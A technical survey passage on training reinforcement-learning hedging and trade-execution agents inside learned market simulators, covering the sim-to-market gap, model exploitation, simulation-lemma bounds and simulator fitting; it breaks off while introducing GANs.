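# Training trading and hedging agents in a learned market simulator

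## The trading problem and the reasons for training in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying them and scoring the results. Researchers have applied it to trading for more than twenty years. The program makes mistakes as it learns, and in a real market those mistakes cost money. One alternative is to train it in a learned market simulator, which is a model, usually a neural network, that developers fit to market data and then use to generate new market histories for the program to trade in. The simulator is never fully accurate, and the difference between the program's performance in the simulator and in the real market is called the sim-to-market gap.

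At each step, the trading program, called the agent, observes a state $s$ (what it can see of the market and its own position), takes an action $a$ (a trade) and receives a reward $r$ (a gain or a loss). The environment then makes a transition to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the observed state into an action, and a rollout is one simulated run of the policy. Most algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rewards count for roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. This number of steps is called the effective horizon. The algorithm needs many samples from $P$ but doesn't need a formula for it.

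### Hedging an option

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price $K$, the strike, on a fixed date $T$. If the share price on that date is $S_T$, the bank that sold the option owes $Z = \max(S_T - K, 0)$. The bank collects a premium $p_0$ at the start and then hedges by holding shares and adjusting the number as the price moves, so that gains on the shares offset what it may owe.

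The usual formulation comes from Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*. At trading date $k$ the state consists of the market information so far and the number of shares already held, $\delta_{k-1}$. The action is the new holding $\delta_k$. The transition takes the share price from $S_k$ to $S_{k+1}$. The bank's final profit or loss is

$$PL = -Z + p_0 + \sum_k \delta_k (S_{k+1} - S_k) - \sum_k c_k(\delta_k - \delta_{k-1}),$$

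where $c_k$ is the transaction cost, often a fixed fraction of the value traded.

Suppose the share and the strike both start at 100, the premium is 1.69, trading costs 0.1% of value, and the bank trades only twice. It buys half a share. The price rises to 104, the bank raises its holding to 0.8, and the share ends at 106. The shares earn 0.5 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.60, trading costs 0.08, and the bank owes 6 on the option, so it loses 0.79 after counting the premium. Suppose instead that the price falls to 96, the bank cuts its holding to 0.2, and the share ends at 97. The bank then loses 0.19. Without a hedge, it would have lost 4.31 in the first case and gained 1.69 in the second, so hedging removes most of the large loss but also removes the gain.

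The average of $PL$ is therefore a poor objective. Deep hedging instead looks for the trades that minimise a risk measure $\rho$ of the final result:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \rho\Big(-Z + \sum_k \delta_k (S_{k+1} - S_k) - \sum_k c_k(\delta_k - \delta_{k-1})\Big).$$

Buehler and colleagues require $\rho$ to be a convex risk measure. This means that a better position never has higher risk, mixing two positions never gives more risk than the weighted average of their risks, and adding cash lowers the risk by the amount added. Because of the cash property, the minimisation can be done without knowing the premium. A common choice of $\rho$ is expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst outcomes. In a test market with thirty daily trades and no transaction costs, the standard theoretical price of the option was 1.69. The minimum premium that made the position acceptable was 1.94 when $\rho$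 averaged over the worst half of outcomes, and 3.49 when it averaged over the worst 1%.

This objective depends only on the final sum, while most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to use a reward at every step. *Deep Bellman Hedging* (Buehler, Murray and Wood, 2022) gives a stepwise version. The state is the portfolio and the market, the action is the quantity of hedging instruments to buy, and the reward is the day's change in the value of the whole position, plus any cash it pays out, minus the cost of the trade.

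### Executing a large order

The other task begins after someone has decided to trade. For example, a pension fund might want to buy a large block of shares within a set time as cheaply as possible.

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best available prices. At each price, the exchange fills the earliest order first. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example book, with prices in dollars. The highest buy order (the best bid) is at 585.33. Sellers offer 200 shares at 585.94 (the best ask), 200 at 585.98, 200 at 586.10 and 300 at 586.89. The mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best ask, is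 585.635.

A market order for 600 shares empties the three cheapest levels and fills at an average price of 586.01, which is 0.37, or about 6 basis points (hundredths of a percent), above the mid-price before the trade. The best ask is now 586.89, so the mid-price has risen by almost half a dollar before any other trader acts. This rise is the mechanical part of market impact, the price change that an agent's own trading causes. To reduce their impact, traders split a large order into a sequence of small ones, called a metaorder, but the price may move away while they trade.

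Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (2006), treated this as a learning problem, using NASDAQ data. Their agent had to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares in two or eight minutes. Its state held the elapsed time, the shares still to trade, and a few coarse summaries of the order book. Each action set the limit price for all remaining shares, relative to the current best bid or ask. The reward was the cash from whatever traded, and a market order at the end traded any remainder at whatever price was available. They measured cost against the mid-price at the start, as in the example above, and reported that the learned policies achieved relative improvements of up to 50% over the baselines.

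### Four places to train

| Where the policy trains | Histories available | After the agent's order |
|---|---|---|
| Live trading | One, in real time | The real market responds |
| Replay of recorded data | One, repeatable | The recorded orders arrive unchanged |
| Hand-specified model | Unlimited | The designer's rules apply |
| Learned simulator | Unlimited | No response, or one inferred from past orders |

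Only live trading shows how the market truly responds to an agent's orders, but it produces data far too slowly for training. In their largest hedging experiment, Buehler and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps, by default on 256 simulated paths each. At that setting, the agent trains on 51 million paths of thirty trading days, or around six million years of daily trading. Trading problems with simpler market models also need many simulations. Jerome and Savani (2022) used between 10,000 and a million rollouts in *Model-based gym environments for limit order book trading*. Live experiments are also less informative than a firm might hope because, as Balch and colleagues point out, nobody can observe how the market would have moved without the order.

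Replay means running a policy on recorded market data, as in the usual backtest. Its advantage over any model is that the prices are real, and it is still used for training as well as testing. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) deliberately avoids a simulator and trains its hedging agent directly on S&P 500 option data. But there is only one recorded history, and how much this matters depends heavily on the task. Nevmyvaka and colleagues cut a year of data into about 45,000 two-minute episodes, whereas the same year contains only eight separate thirty-day hedges. A network trained on so few examples can fit chance patterns in that period, and a researcher who tests many policies on the same record will find some that did well by luck.

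Replay also cannot react to the agent's trades. After the 600-share purchase above, the next recorded orders arrive as though those shares were still on offer. In 100 separate tests, Balch and colleagues inserted a large buy order into a recorded NASDAQ morning and compared the price with the original record. The price jumped, then drifted back towards its old path. They then placed a large order in an artificial market of 100 simple trading programs, running each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the order and once without. In this market, the price settled at a new level. They do not claim to know which result is right, though they note that the lasting effect fits existing models of price impact better.

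Replay can also overstate the immediate price impact of a large order. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) ran a program that bought steadily for five minutes and accounted for about 70% of the volume traded. The price climbed further in replay than in their reactive simulator, because nobody refilled the emptied price levels, and it fell back quickly once the buying stopped. A policy trained on replay may therefore learn to give too much weight to a large order's immediate cost and none to its lasting effect.

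Nevmyvaka and colleagues knew of the problem. In training, they assumed that the agent's trades left later order books unchanged, and they defended this assumption with good results on test data where the trades did alter the book. Those results account for the trades' mechanical effect on the book, but not for other traders reacting to the agent's trades, because the test still used their recorded orders.

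A hand-specified model replaces the record with equations. In the Black-Scholes model the share price moves at random with constant volatility $\sigma$: $dS_t = S_t(\mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t)$, where $W_t$ is a random walk in continuous time (Brownian motion) and $\mu$ is the drift, the expected rate of change. The Heston model lets the variance $V_t$ move too:

$$dS_t = \sqrt{V_t}\,S_t\,dB_t, \qquad dV_t = \alpha(b - V_t)\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{V_t}\,dW_t.$$

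Variance returns to a long-run level $b$ at speed $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ now sets how much the variance fluctuates. A negative correlation between $B$ and $W$ makes volatility tend to rise when prices fall. Such models are fast; the software of Jerome and Savani produces 1,000 rollouts in 0.2 seconds. They also have known solutions that researchers can check a learned policy against. In a Heston market without transaction costs, Buehler and colleagues found that their network, with the milder of the two risk measures above, hedged almost exactly as the textbook strategy does. This is good evidence that the training works, but it does not test whether shares follow the Heston equations.

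For the order book, designers instead write rules for individual traders, an approach called agent-based simulation. These markets do react, but only in the ways the designer specified. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), the flow of orders responds to an imbalance between buyers and sellers in the book. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its agent among noise, tactical and strategic traders. In *Get Real* (2019), Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues compared the simulated markets of that time with real ones on a long list of statistics and found significant discrepancies.

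A learned simulator is fitted to market data. A price-path simulator generates prices that do not depend on the agent's actions, which can be enough for hedging. An order-level simulator generates individual orders and can respond to the agent's own. *Towards Realistic Market Simulations* (2021) presents an early example, a neural network that generates the next order from the current state of the market. The paper argues that such models can in principle supply unlimited data and so avoid over-fitting to one period. This is only partly true, because the simulator is itself learned from a single historical record. Generating more histories adds variety but no information about crashes beyond what that record contains.

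### Policies that learn inside a model

Training in a learned simulator is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the developer first estimates the environment and then uses the estimate to find a policy. The estimate has two parts, a transition function $\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)$ and a prediction of the reward. In trading, the reward is mostly a simple calculation once the prices and fills are known, so nearly all the difficulty is in learning $\hat{P}$.

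Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) set the pattern for training agents with a learned model. A Dyna agent acts in the real environment, updates its policy from each real step, records the step in a model, and then makes further updates on imagined steps from the model. This lets the agent learn more from scarce experience, while new experience keeps correcting the model. Later agents trained for longer without returning to the real environment. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces this development through Ha and Schmidhuber, who in 2018 trained agents entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network, to the Dreamer systems, which learn complex behaviour from imagined rollouts alone. A trading policy trained on generated histories resembles these later systems, and it lacks Dyna's steady correction by real experience unless someone adds it back.

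Buehler and colleagues call their algorithm model-free because it uses only sample paths, not the equations that generated them. The term can mislead, because the paths still came from a model, and their quality limits the quality of the policy.

### Price error and response error

A simulator can be wrong about how prices move when the agent does nothing, and it can be wrong about what the agent's trades do to them. Coletta and colleagues draw this line between "realism in isolation" and "interactive realism", and define the impact $I$ of a metaorder as the expected mid-price with it minus the expected mid-price without it. With hats for the simulator's values, the error in the expected price after a trade splits exactly:

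$$\hat{E}[S \mid \text{trade}] - E[S \mid \text{trade}] = \underbrace{\hat{E}[S \mid \text{no trade}] - E[S \mid \text{no trade}]}_{\text{price error}} + \underbrace{\hat{I} - I}_{\text{response error}}$$

The same division applies to volatility and to extreme moves, which matter more than the average for hedging.

The two errors can cancel. Suppose the 600-share purchase raises the real mid-price by 0.30 on average after a minute, and the price would not have moved without it. A simulator whose price drifts up by 0.20 on its own and rises another 0.10 in response to the order gives the right price after the trade. It is still a bad place to train, because a policy can profit from the false drift by buying early and will underestimate the cost of large orders. Using a simulator's errors in this way is called model exploitation, and either kind of error makes it possible.

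Price error is easier to measure than response error, because a developer can compare simulated histories with recorded ones. Replay has no price error over the period it replays. Response error cannot be measured this way, because a developer can observe the market's path with an order or without it, but never both.

For a bank that hedges a modest option position in a heavily traded share, price error probably dominates, and Buehler, Murray and Wood assume that tomorrow's market does not depend on today's trades. The assumption becomes doubtful as the position grows relative to the market. Buehler and colleagues suggest multiplying the price by $1 + \iota(\delta_k - \delta_{k-1})$ before drawing the next one, where $\iota$ sets the strength of the impact. They add that the hard part is modelling how trading one instrument affects the prices of the others, for example when the bank hedges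 with options as well as shares. A simulator for execution always needs a model of impact, because the task exists only because large orders move prices. If that model is wrong, the policy will not learn how to limit the impact of its own orders, which is what it is trained to do.

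## Why a policy exploits the simulator's errors

Training raises a policy's simulated profit whether that profit comes from a real opportunity or from a simulator error, such as the false upward drift in the example above, because the simulated reward does not distinguish the two. Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of a policy $\pi$ in the real market and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value in the simulator. Training searches for the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat J$, which favours policies that the simulator overestimates, even if its errors average out to zero. The search also leads the policy into states for which the simulator had little data, where the errors tend to be larger.

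### Selecting overestimated policies

Suppose that for any policy fixed in advance, the simulated value equals the real value plus an error that is zero on average. The winner of a search is not fixed in advance, because the errors help to decide which policy wins. Its simulated value is therefore too high on average:

$$E\big[\max_\pi \hat J(\pi)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\pi E\big[\hat J(\pi)\big] = \max_\pi J(\pi).$$

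If ten policies all have a true value of zero, and their simulated values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest simulated value will average about 1.5. With 1,000 policies, it will average about 3.2. Reinforcement learning searches a continuous range of policies, but their errors are not independent, because similar policies share much of their error.

A one-asset example shows how large the effect can be. A trader holds a fraction $x$ of capital in a share and values the holding at

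$$U(x) = x\mu - \tfrac{A}{2}x^2\sigma^2$$

a year, where $\mu$ is the drift in excess of the interest rate, $\sigma$ is the volatility and $A$ is the trader's risk aversion. The second term is a charge for risk, so $U(x)$ is the certain return that the trader would accept in place of the risky one. The best holding is $x^* = \mu/(A\sigma^2)$, and it is worth $U(x^*) = \mu^2/(2A\sigma^2)$.

The trader knows the volatility but has to estimate the drift from $T$ years of prices. One year's return has standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average over $T$ years has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, and the estimate is $\hat\mu = \mu + \sigma Z/\sqrt{T}$, with $Z$ a standard normal variable. A simulator built on this estimate generates prices with drift $\hat\mu$, and a policy trained in it will learn to hold $\hat x = \hat\mu/(A\sigma^2)$. In the simulator this holding is worth $\hat U(\hat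 x) = \hat\mu^2/(2A\sigma^2)$. Since $E[\hat\mu^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2/T$,

$$E[\hat U(\hat x)] = U(x^*) + \frac{1}{2AT}.$$

In the real market the same holding earns the drift $\mu$ instead of $\hat\mu$, so

$$E[U(\hat x)] = E\left[\frac{\hat\mu\,\mu}{A\sigma^2} - \frac{\hat\mu^2}{2A\sigma^2}\right] = U(x^*) - \frac{1}{2AT}.$$

On average, the simulator overstates the best achievable result by $1/(2AT)$, and the policy's real result falls short of that best by the same amount. Neither gap depends on volatility. With $A = 2$, ten years of data and zero true drift, the policy is worth an average of +2.5% a year in the simulator and −2.5% in the market.

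For example, if volatility is 20%, the standard error of the drift estimated from ten years of data is 6.3% a year. Suppose the true drift is zero but the sample shows +6.3%. The policy then puts 79% of capital into the share. In the simulator it earns an expected 5% a year, or 2.5% after a risk charge of 2.5%. In the real market the expected profit is zero and the risk charge remains, so the result is −2.5%. If the sample shows −6.3% instead, the policy sells the share short and both results are the same, so the simulator shows a profit from an error in either direction. The −2.5% is a penalty for taking risk with no expected return. The average cash loss is zero before trading costs.

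With several independent assets, the amounts add up. For 20 assets without drift, the simulated value is +50% a year and the real value is −50%. The Sharpe ratio (expected yearly profit divided by its standard deviation) is about 1.4 in the simulator, which would please many traders but is entirely due to estimation noise.

Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, derive the real shortfall for $N$ assets as $N/(2AT)$ and add that an investor does better holding nothing when the squared Sharpe ratio of the true best portfolio is below $N/T$. With 20 assets and ten years of data, the true Sharpe ratio has to exceed 1.4 before the estimated optimum beats holding nothing.

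Paulsen and Söhl (2016), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, call the overstatement "noise fit" and the real shortfall "estimation error". They correct an optimised Sharpe ratio $\hat\rho$ for both by subtracting $k/(T\hat\rho)$, where $k$ is the number of parameters that affect it and $T$ is the number of years of data. If a strategy has five such parameters and an optimised Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years, its expected Sharpe ratio on new data is 0.5. The correction suits strategies with a few parameters, but it gives no usable figure for a neural network with thousands of weights trained on ten years of history.

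Extra rollouts don't shrink the gap, because $T$ counts years of recorded data. Kan and Zhou point out that recording prices more often improves the estimate of volatility but not the estimate of drift, which depends only on the first and last prices. When the investor must also estimate volatilities and correlations, their formula for the 20 driftless assets gives a shortfall of 91% a year with monthly data and 51% with daily data, compared with 50% when only the drift is uncertain. Halving that 50% would take another ten years of prices, and the drift would have to stay the same over the whole period.

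### Moving to states with little data

Unlike the false drift in this example, which is the same in every state, a neural simulator's errors vary from state to state. Training minimises the average error over recorded data, so rare market conditions barely affect the fit. A trained policy need not visit states in the same proportions as the traders who produced the data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) likewise locates exploitation where data coverage is thin, and gives the example of a maze in which one simulated route reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall.

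An order-level simulator may misjudge the price impact of very large orders. If the record contains millions of purchases of a few hundred shares and almost none of 20,000, the simulator has to extrapolate the impact of the larger purchases. If it underestimates that impact, an execution policy will learn to buy everything at once. If it overestimates the impact, the policy will avoid large orders and at most miss an opportunity. Training therefore steers the policy towards errors that make its trades look better than they are. These errors are larger for very large orders than for common ones because the simulator has so little data on them.

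A policy has fewer ways to exploit errors in a price-path simulator, because its trades can't push prices into states unlike the training data. But it can still choose when to hold a large position. Suppose the training data contains five sharp falls, prices happened to recover quickly after each one, and the simulator has learned that they usually do. A policy that buys heavily after every fall will then earn much of its simulated profit in the states with the least evidence.

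Errors also compound over a rollout. A developer usually fits the simulator to predict the next step from real histories, but when the simulator runs, each step starts from its own previous output. If it generates a slightly unrealistic order book, the next step starts from a slightly unfamiliar input, and its prediction is likely to be worse. In training, these errors compound along the trajectories that the policy chooses. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, notes that longer rollouts let a policy learn from more distant consequences of its actions but also lead to more compounding error and more exploitation of the simulator's errors. Short rollouts are a common remedy, but they have drawbacks for trading.

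Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, bound how fast the simulated and market histories can separate. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, across all states and actions, between the simulator's and the market's probabilities for any event at the next step. After $t$ steps, their probability distributions over states still overlap by at least $(1-\delta)^t$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the guaranteed overlap is 74% after 30 steps and 37% after 100. Adding up the errors instead would leave no guaranteed overlap after 100 steps.

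### The 2018 video-game experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains a well-known early demonstration of model exploitation. The agent played a scenario of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

The simulator's training data came from 10,000 recorded games played with random actions. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die, and this network served as the simulator. The policy, a linear rule with 1,088 parameters, was trained entirely in simulation to survive as long as possible, then tested in the real game.

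In Ha and Schmidhuber's early runs, the policy moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The researchers attribute such policies mainly to states far from the training data. They also say the policy could observe the simulator's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the simulation. A trading policy that receives a simulator's hidden variables as inputs has a similar advantage, but those variables don't exist in a live market.

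The simulator did not predict a single next frame. It produced a probability distribution and drew from it, and a setting called the temperature controlled how random the draws were. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each over 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
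| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier result on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies scored almost perfectly in simulation and slightly worse than random actions in the game. But at 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have scored well there, so that result is more evidence of a broken simulator than of a policy that had learned to exploit its errors. A better measure of an ordinary gap is the result at 1.00, where scores were about a quarter lower in the game than in simulation. At higher temperatures, the simulation was harder than the game, and the policies scored better in the game.

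Added randomness helped because the policy could no longer rely on one precise sequence of false events. But the best temperature, 1.15, can be identified only from the real scores. Finding it took hundreds of real games, which cost almost nothing in Doom, but similar trials in a market would be expensive. Randomness is also less effective against a persistent error such as a false drift. In the one-asset example, doubling the simulated volatility cuts the position to a quarter of its size and the real shortfall from 2.5% to 0.16%, but it would also give up 56% of the value of a correctly estimated drift.

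Simulators have improved greatly since 2018. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes Dreamer 4, which trains an agent to play Minecraft inside a video model learned largely from recorded play. Another recent system, World-VLA-Loop, addresses the coverage problem by feeding the updated policy's rollouts back into the model. But Zidan and colleagues still list model exploitation as a central concern in 2026, and warn that a model with good prediction scores is not necessarily the most useful one for training a policy.

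### How far simulated and real values can differ

The simulation lemma turns a limit on one-step error into a limit on the error in a policy's value. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator's expected reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$ in any state, and its transition error is at most $\delta$ as defined above. Then for every policy,

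$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

An error in the reward grows in proportion to the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. An error in the transitions grows roughly with its square, because a wrong step affects all the steps after it. This version of the lemma counts the same lost probability more than once, and with long horizons it can exceed the largest value any policy could have. Lobel and Parr replace it with

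$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

and show by construction that no smaller bound can hold in general.

The construction applies naturally to trading. Suppose a strategy earns 1 a day for as long as some market opportunity lasts. In the real market, the opportunity has a 1% chance each day of disappearing for good, but the simulator omits this risk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the strategy is worth 100 in the simulator and about 50 in the market, so an error of one percentage point in a daily probability doubles the apparent value. The original lemma allows an error of 99 in this case, while the tighter bound equals the actual error of about 50.

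The lemma concerns one policy in two environments. To find the cost of training in the wrong one, compare the real values of the best policy $\pi^*$ and the trained policy $\hat\pi$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the simulator, so the loss is at most twice the lemma's bound. In the drift example, the three brackets average 0, −2.5% and +5%, which gives the real shortfall of 2.5%. The simulator is right on average about the policy that is best in the real market, so all of the loss comes from its overestimate of the policy that training chose.

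### Reversed rankings

A simulator could misjudge every policy's profit and still be a good place to train, provided that it put the policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation in these terms. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

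The two policies rank in opposite orders in the simulator and in the real market. This definition is broader than the one used so far because it requires only that such a pair exists, even if a training run never encounters it.

The paper's main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy close enough to it. One example is the set of all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. On any such set, an imperfect simulator is exploitable unless all the policies have the same value in the simulator, all have the same value in reality, or every pair of policies ranks in the same order in both.

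A small change in any policy's action probabilities can raise or lower its real value and its simulated value. If the directions of steepest improvement for the two values differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. Avoiding reversed pairs therefore requires the two directions to agree throughout the open set. Policy values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to all policies, and the real and simulated values then rank all policies in the same order.

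The drift example shows such a reversal, although its continuous holdings fall outside the theorem. When the true drift is zero and the estimate is 6.3%, the real value falls and the simulated value rises as the holding grows from 0 to 79% of capital, so the simulator ranks any two holdings in that range in the wrong order.

The theorem also holds if the set contains only policies close to the best achievable value, or only nearly deterministic ones, so reversals aren't limited to absurd policies. A shortlist of a few policies isn't automatically safe either, and the paper gives no general condition that rules out reversals on a finite set.

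### The safe horizon

Many reversals will be too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A pair of policies counts only if reality prefers one by more than $\varepsilon$ and the simulator prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. For this to happen, the simulator must misjudge at least one of the two policies by more than $\varepsilon$. The tight simulation lemma limits that error. Setting its bound equal to $\varepsilon$, with no error in the reward, and solving for the effective horizon gives a limit $H$, which the paper calls the safe horizon:

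$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}.$$

No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists if the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most $H$. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the transition error. An error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and 0.001 allows about 33. A horizon of 100 steps requires an error of about 0.0001. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues (2015), who recommended shorter horizons when data is scarce.

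The square root arises partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the largest possible total reward grows with the horizon. If the tolerance is instead 10% of that maximum, the same bound allows 12 steps at an error of 0.01 and 112 steps at 0.001, so reducing the error tenfold lengthens the allowed horizon roughly tenfold.

An error of 0.01 is not large for financial data. If the trader with ten years of daily prices has a drift estimate that is off by one standard error, the distribution of daily returns shifts by only 0.02 of its standard deviation, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.008. At a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 12 trading days, less than half the length of the thirty-day hedges in the previous section. That tolerance is also generous. Trading rewards don't lie between 0 and 1, and after rescaling, a tolerance of 1 equals the whole range of the daily reward.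 If daily results run from −5% to +5% of capital, the formula rules out only reversals larger than 10% of capital.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily lead to failure. The paper compares its bound with the actual reversals in small examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10. In one, the transition error was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. In another, the error was only 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. How much a policy can gain from an error depends on where the error is as well as how large it is.

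A trading firm also cannot measure $\delta$, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, including orders that nobody has ever placed. The proofs assume finite numbers of states and actions and an agent that observes the full state, while a market has a vast range of possible order books and participants whose intentions are hidden. I would therefore not use the formula to set a discount factor, but it is useful for showing how quickly the required accuracy rises with the horizon.

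Some evidence also suggests that exploitation can be slight in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests an agent that plans inside a learned model and replans at every step. When the agent had to swing up a jointed pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper credits the short planning horizon and constant replanning, both of which are missing when a policy trains for long periods in a market simulator without new data. The paper also reports this comparison for only one task, and a pendulum obeys fixed laws that a model can learn accurately.

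### Exploitation and reward hacking

Model exploitation resembles reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward but does badly at what its designers wanted. Model exploitation can occur even when the reward is exactly right, because the simulator wrongly predicts the consequences of the agent's actions.

Suppose a firm rewards a policy for the value of its holdings at the mid-price and ignores the cost of selling them. The policy may build up a huge position in a thinly traded share. This is reward hacking, and the policy would score well in the real market too, at least until the firm tried to sell. Now suppose the reward includes the cost of selling, but the simulated order book refills too quickly after each sale. The policy may build up the same position, this time by exploiting the simulator's error. Its score will drop in live trading because real buyers don't return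 as fast.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that whenever a faulty simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, there is also a faulty reward that reverses them under the true transitions. The converse fails when neither the reward nor the policies depend on the state, because changing the reward can then alter the ranking but changing the transitions cannot.

Whether the fault is in the reward or the simulator determines what a trading firm needs to repair. Most trading rewards are simple sums of cash flows and costs, which a developer can check line by line. But a correct reward doesn't protect against false prices or fills in the simulator, because the policy can earn simulated profit from them under the reward rule the firm intended.

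## Choosing and fitting the simulator

A price-path simulator is enough if the agent's trades are too small to move prices. Otherwise the agent usually needs an order-level simulator. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, give a common approximation for the impact of a metaorder of $Q$ shares:

$$I \approx Y\,\sigma_d\sqrt{Q/V_d},$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the share's daily volatility, $V_d$ is its daily trading volume and $Y$ is a constant. Suppose $Y$ is 1 and daily volatility is 2%. A hedging trade of 0.01% of the day's volume then moves the price by 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% trading cost in the first hedging example. A block of 1% of the day's volume moves it by 0.2%, twice that cost, and an execution policy has to learn about a cost of that size.

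The length of the task matters too, because an order-level simulator generates one message (a new order or a cancellation) at a time. *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,024 messages cover about two to five minutes of trading in a heavily traded US share. At that rate, a thirty-day hedge would need between 2.4 and 6 million messages, compared with thirty steps in a daily price-path simulator. A bank whose hedging does move prices would probably do better to add an impact rule, like the price multiplier described earlier, to a price-path simulator than to generate thirty days of orders.

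### How much history there is

*Risk-Neutral Market Simulation* (Wiese and Murray, 2022) fits a price-path simulator to ten years of daily data on the Eurostoxx 50 share index and its options. The data cover 2,543 trading days, or 42 separate 60-day windows. A developer can cut 2,484 overlapping windows instead, but neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 days, so the extra windows add little information. If two of the 42 separate windows contain a crash, the estimated frequency of crashes is 4.8%, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. A bank that wants to limit its average loss over the worst 1% of 60-day outcomes has even less relevant data, because 42 windows contain fewer than one such outcome on average.

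Shorter windows give more training examples, but the developer then has to decide how to join the simulated windows. Bühler, Horvath and colleagues (2020), in *A Data-Driven Market Simulator for Small Data Environments*, count about 250 monthly paths, 1,000 weekly paths or 5,000 daily returns in twenty years of data. Wiese and Murray's simulator generates one day at a time, so it can learn from more than 2,500 day-to-day changes, but this assumes that today's state contains everything relevant to tomorrow. If a crisis's chance of ending depends on how long it has lasted, and the state leaves that out, simulated crises will be too long or too short even if each simulated day looks realistic.

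### Fitting and sampling price paths

Most neural price-path simulators draw random numbers and pass them through a network that turns them into returns. The simulators differ mainly in how the developer fits the network.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a simulated path, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a path $x$ is real:

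$$\min_G \max_D \; E_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + E_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

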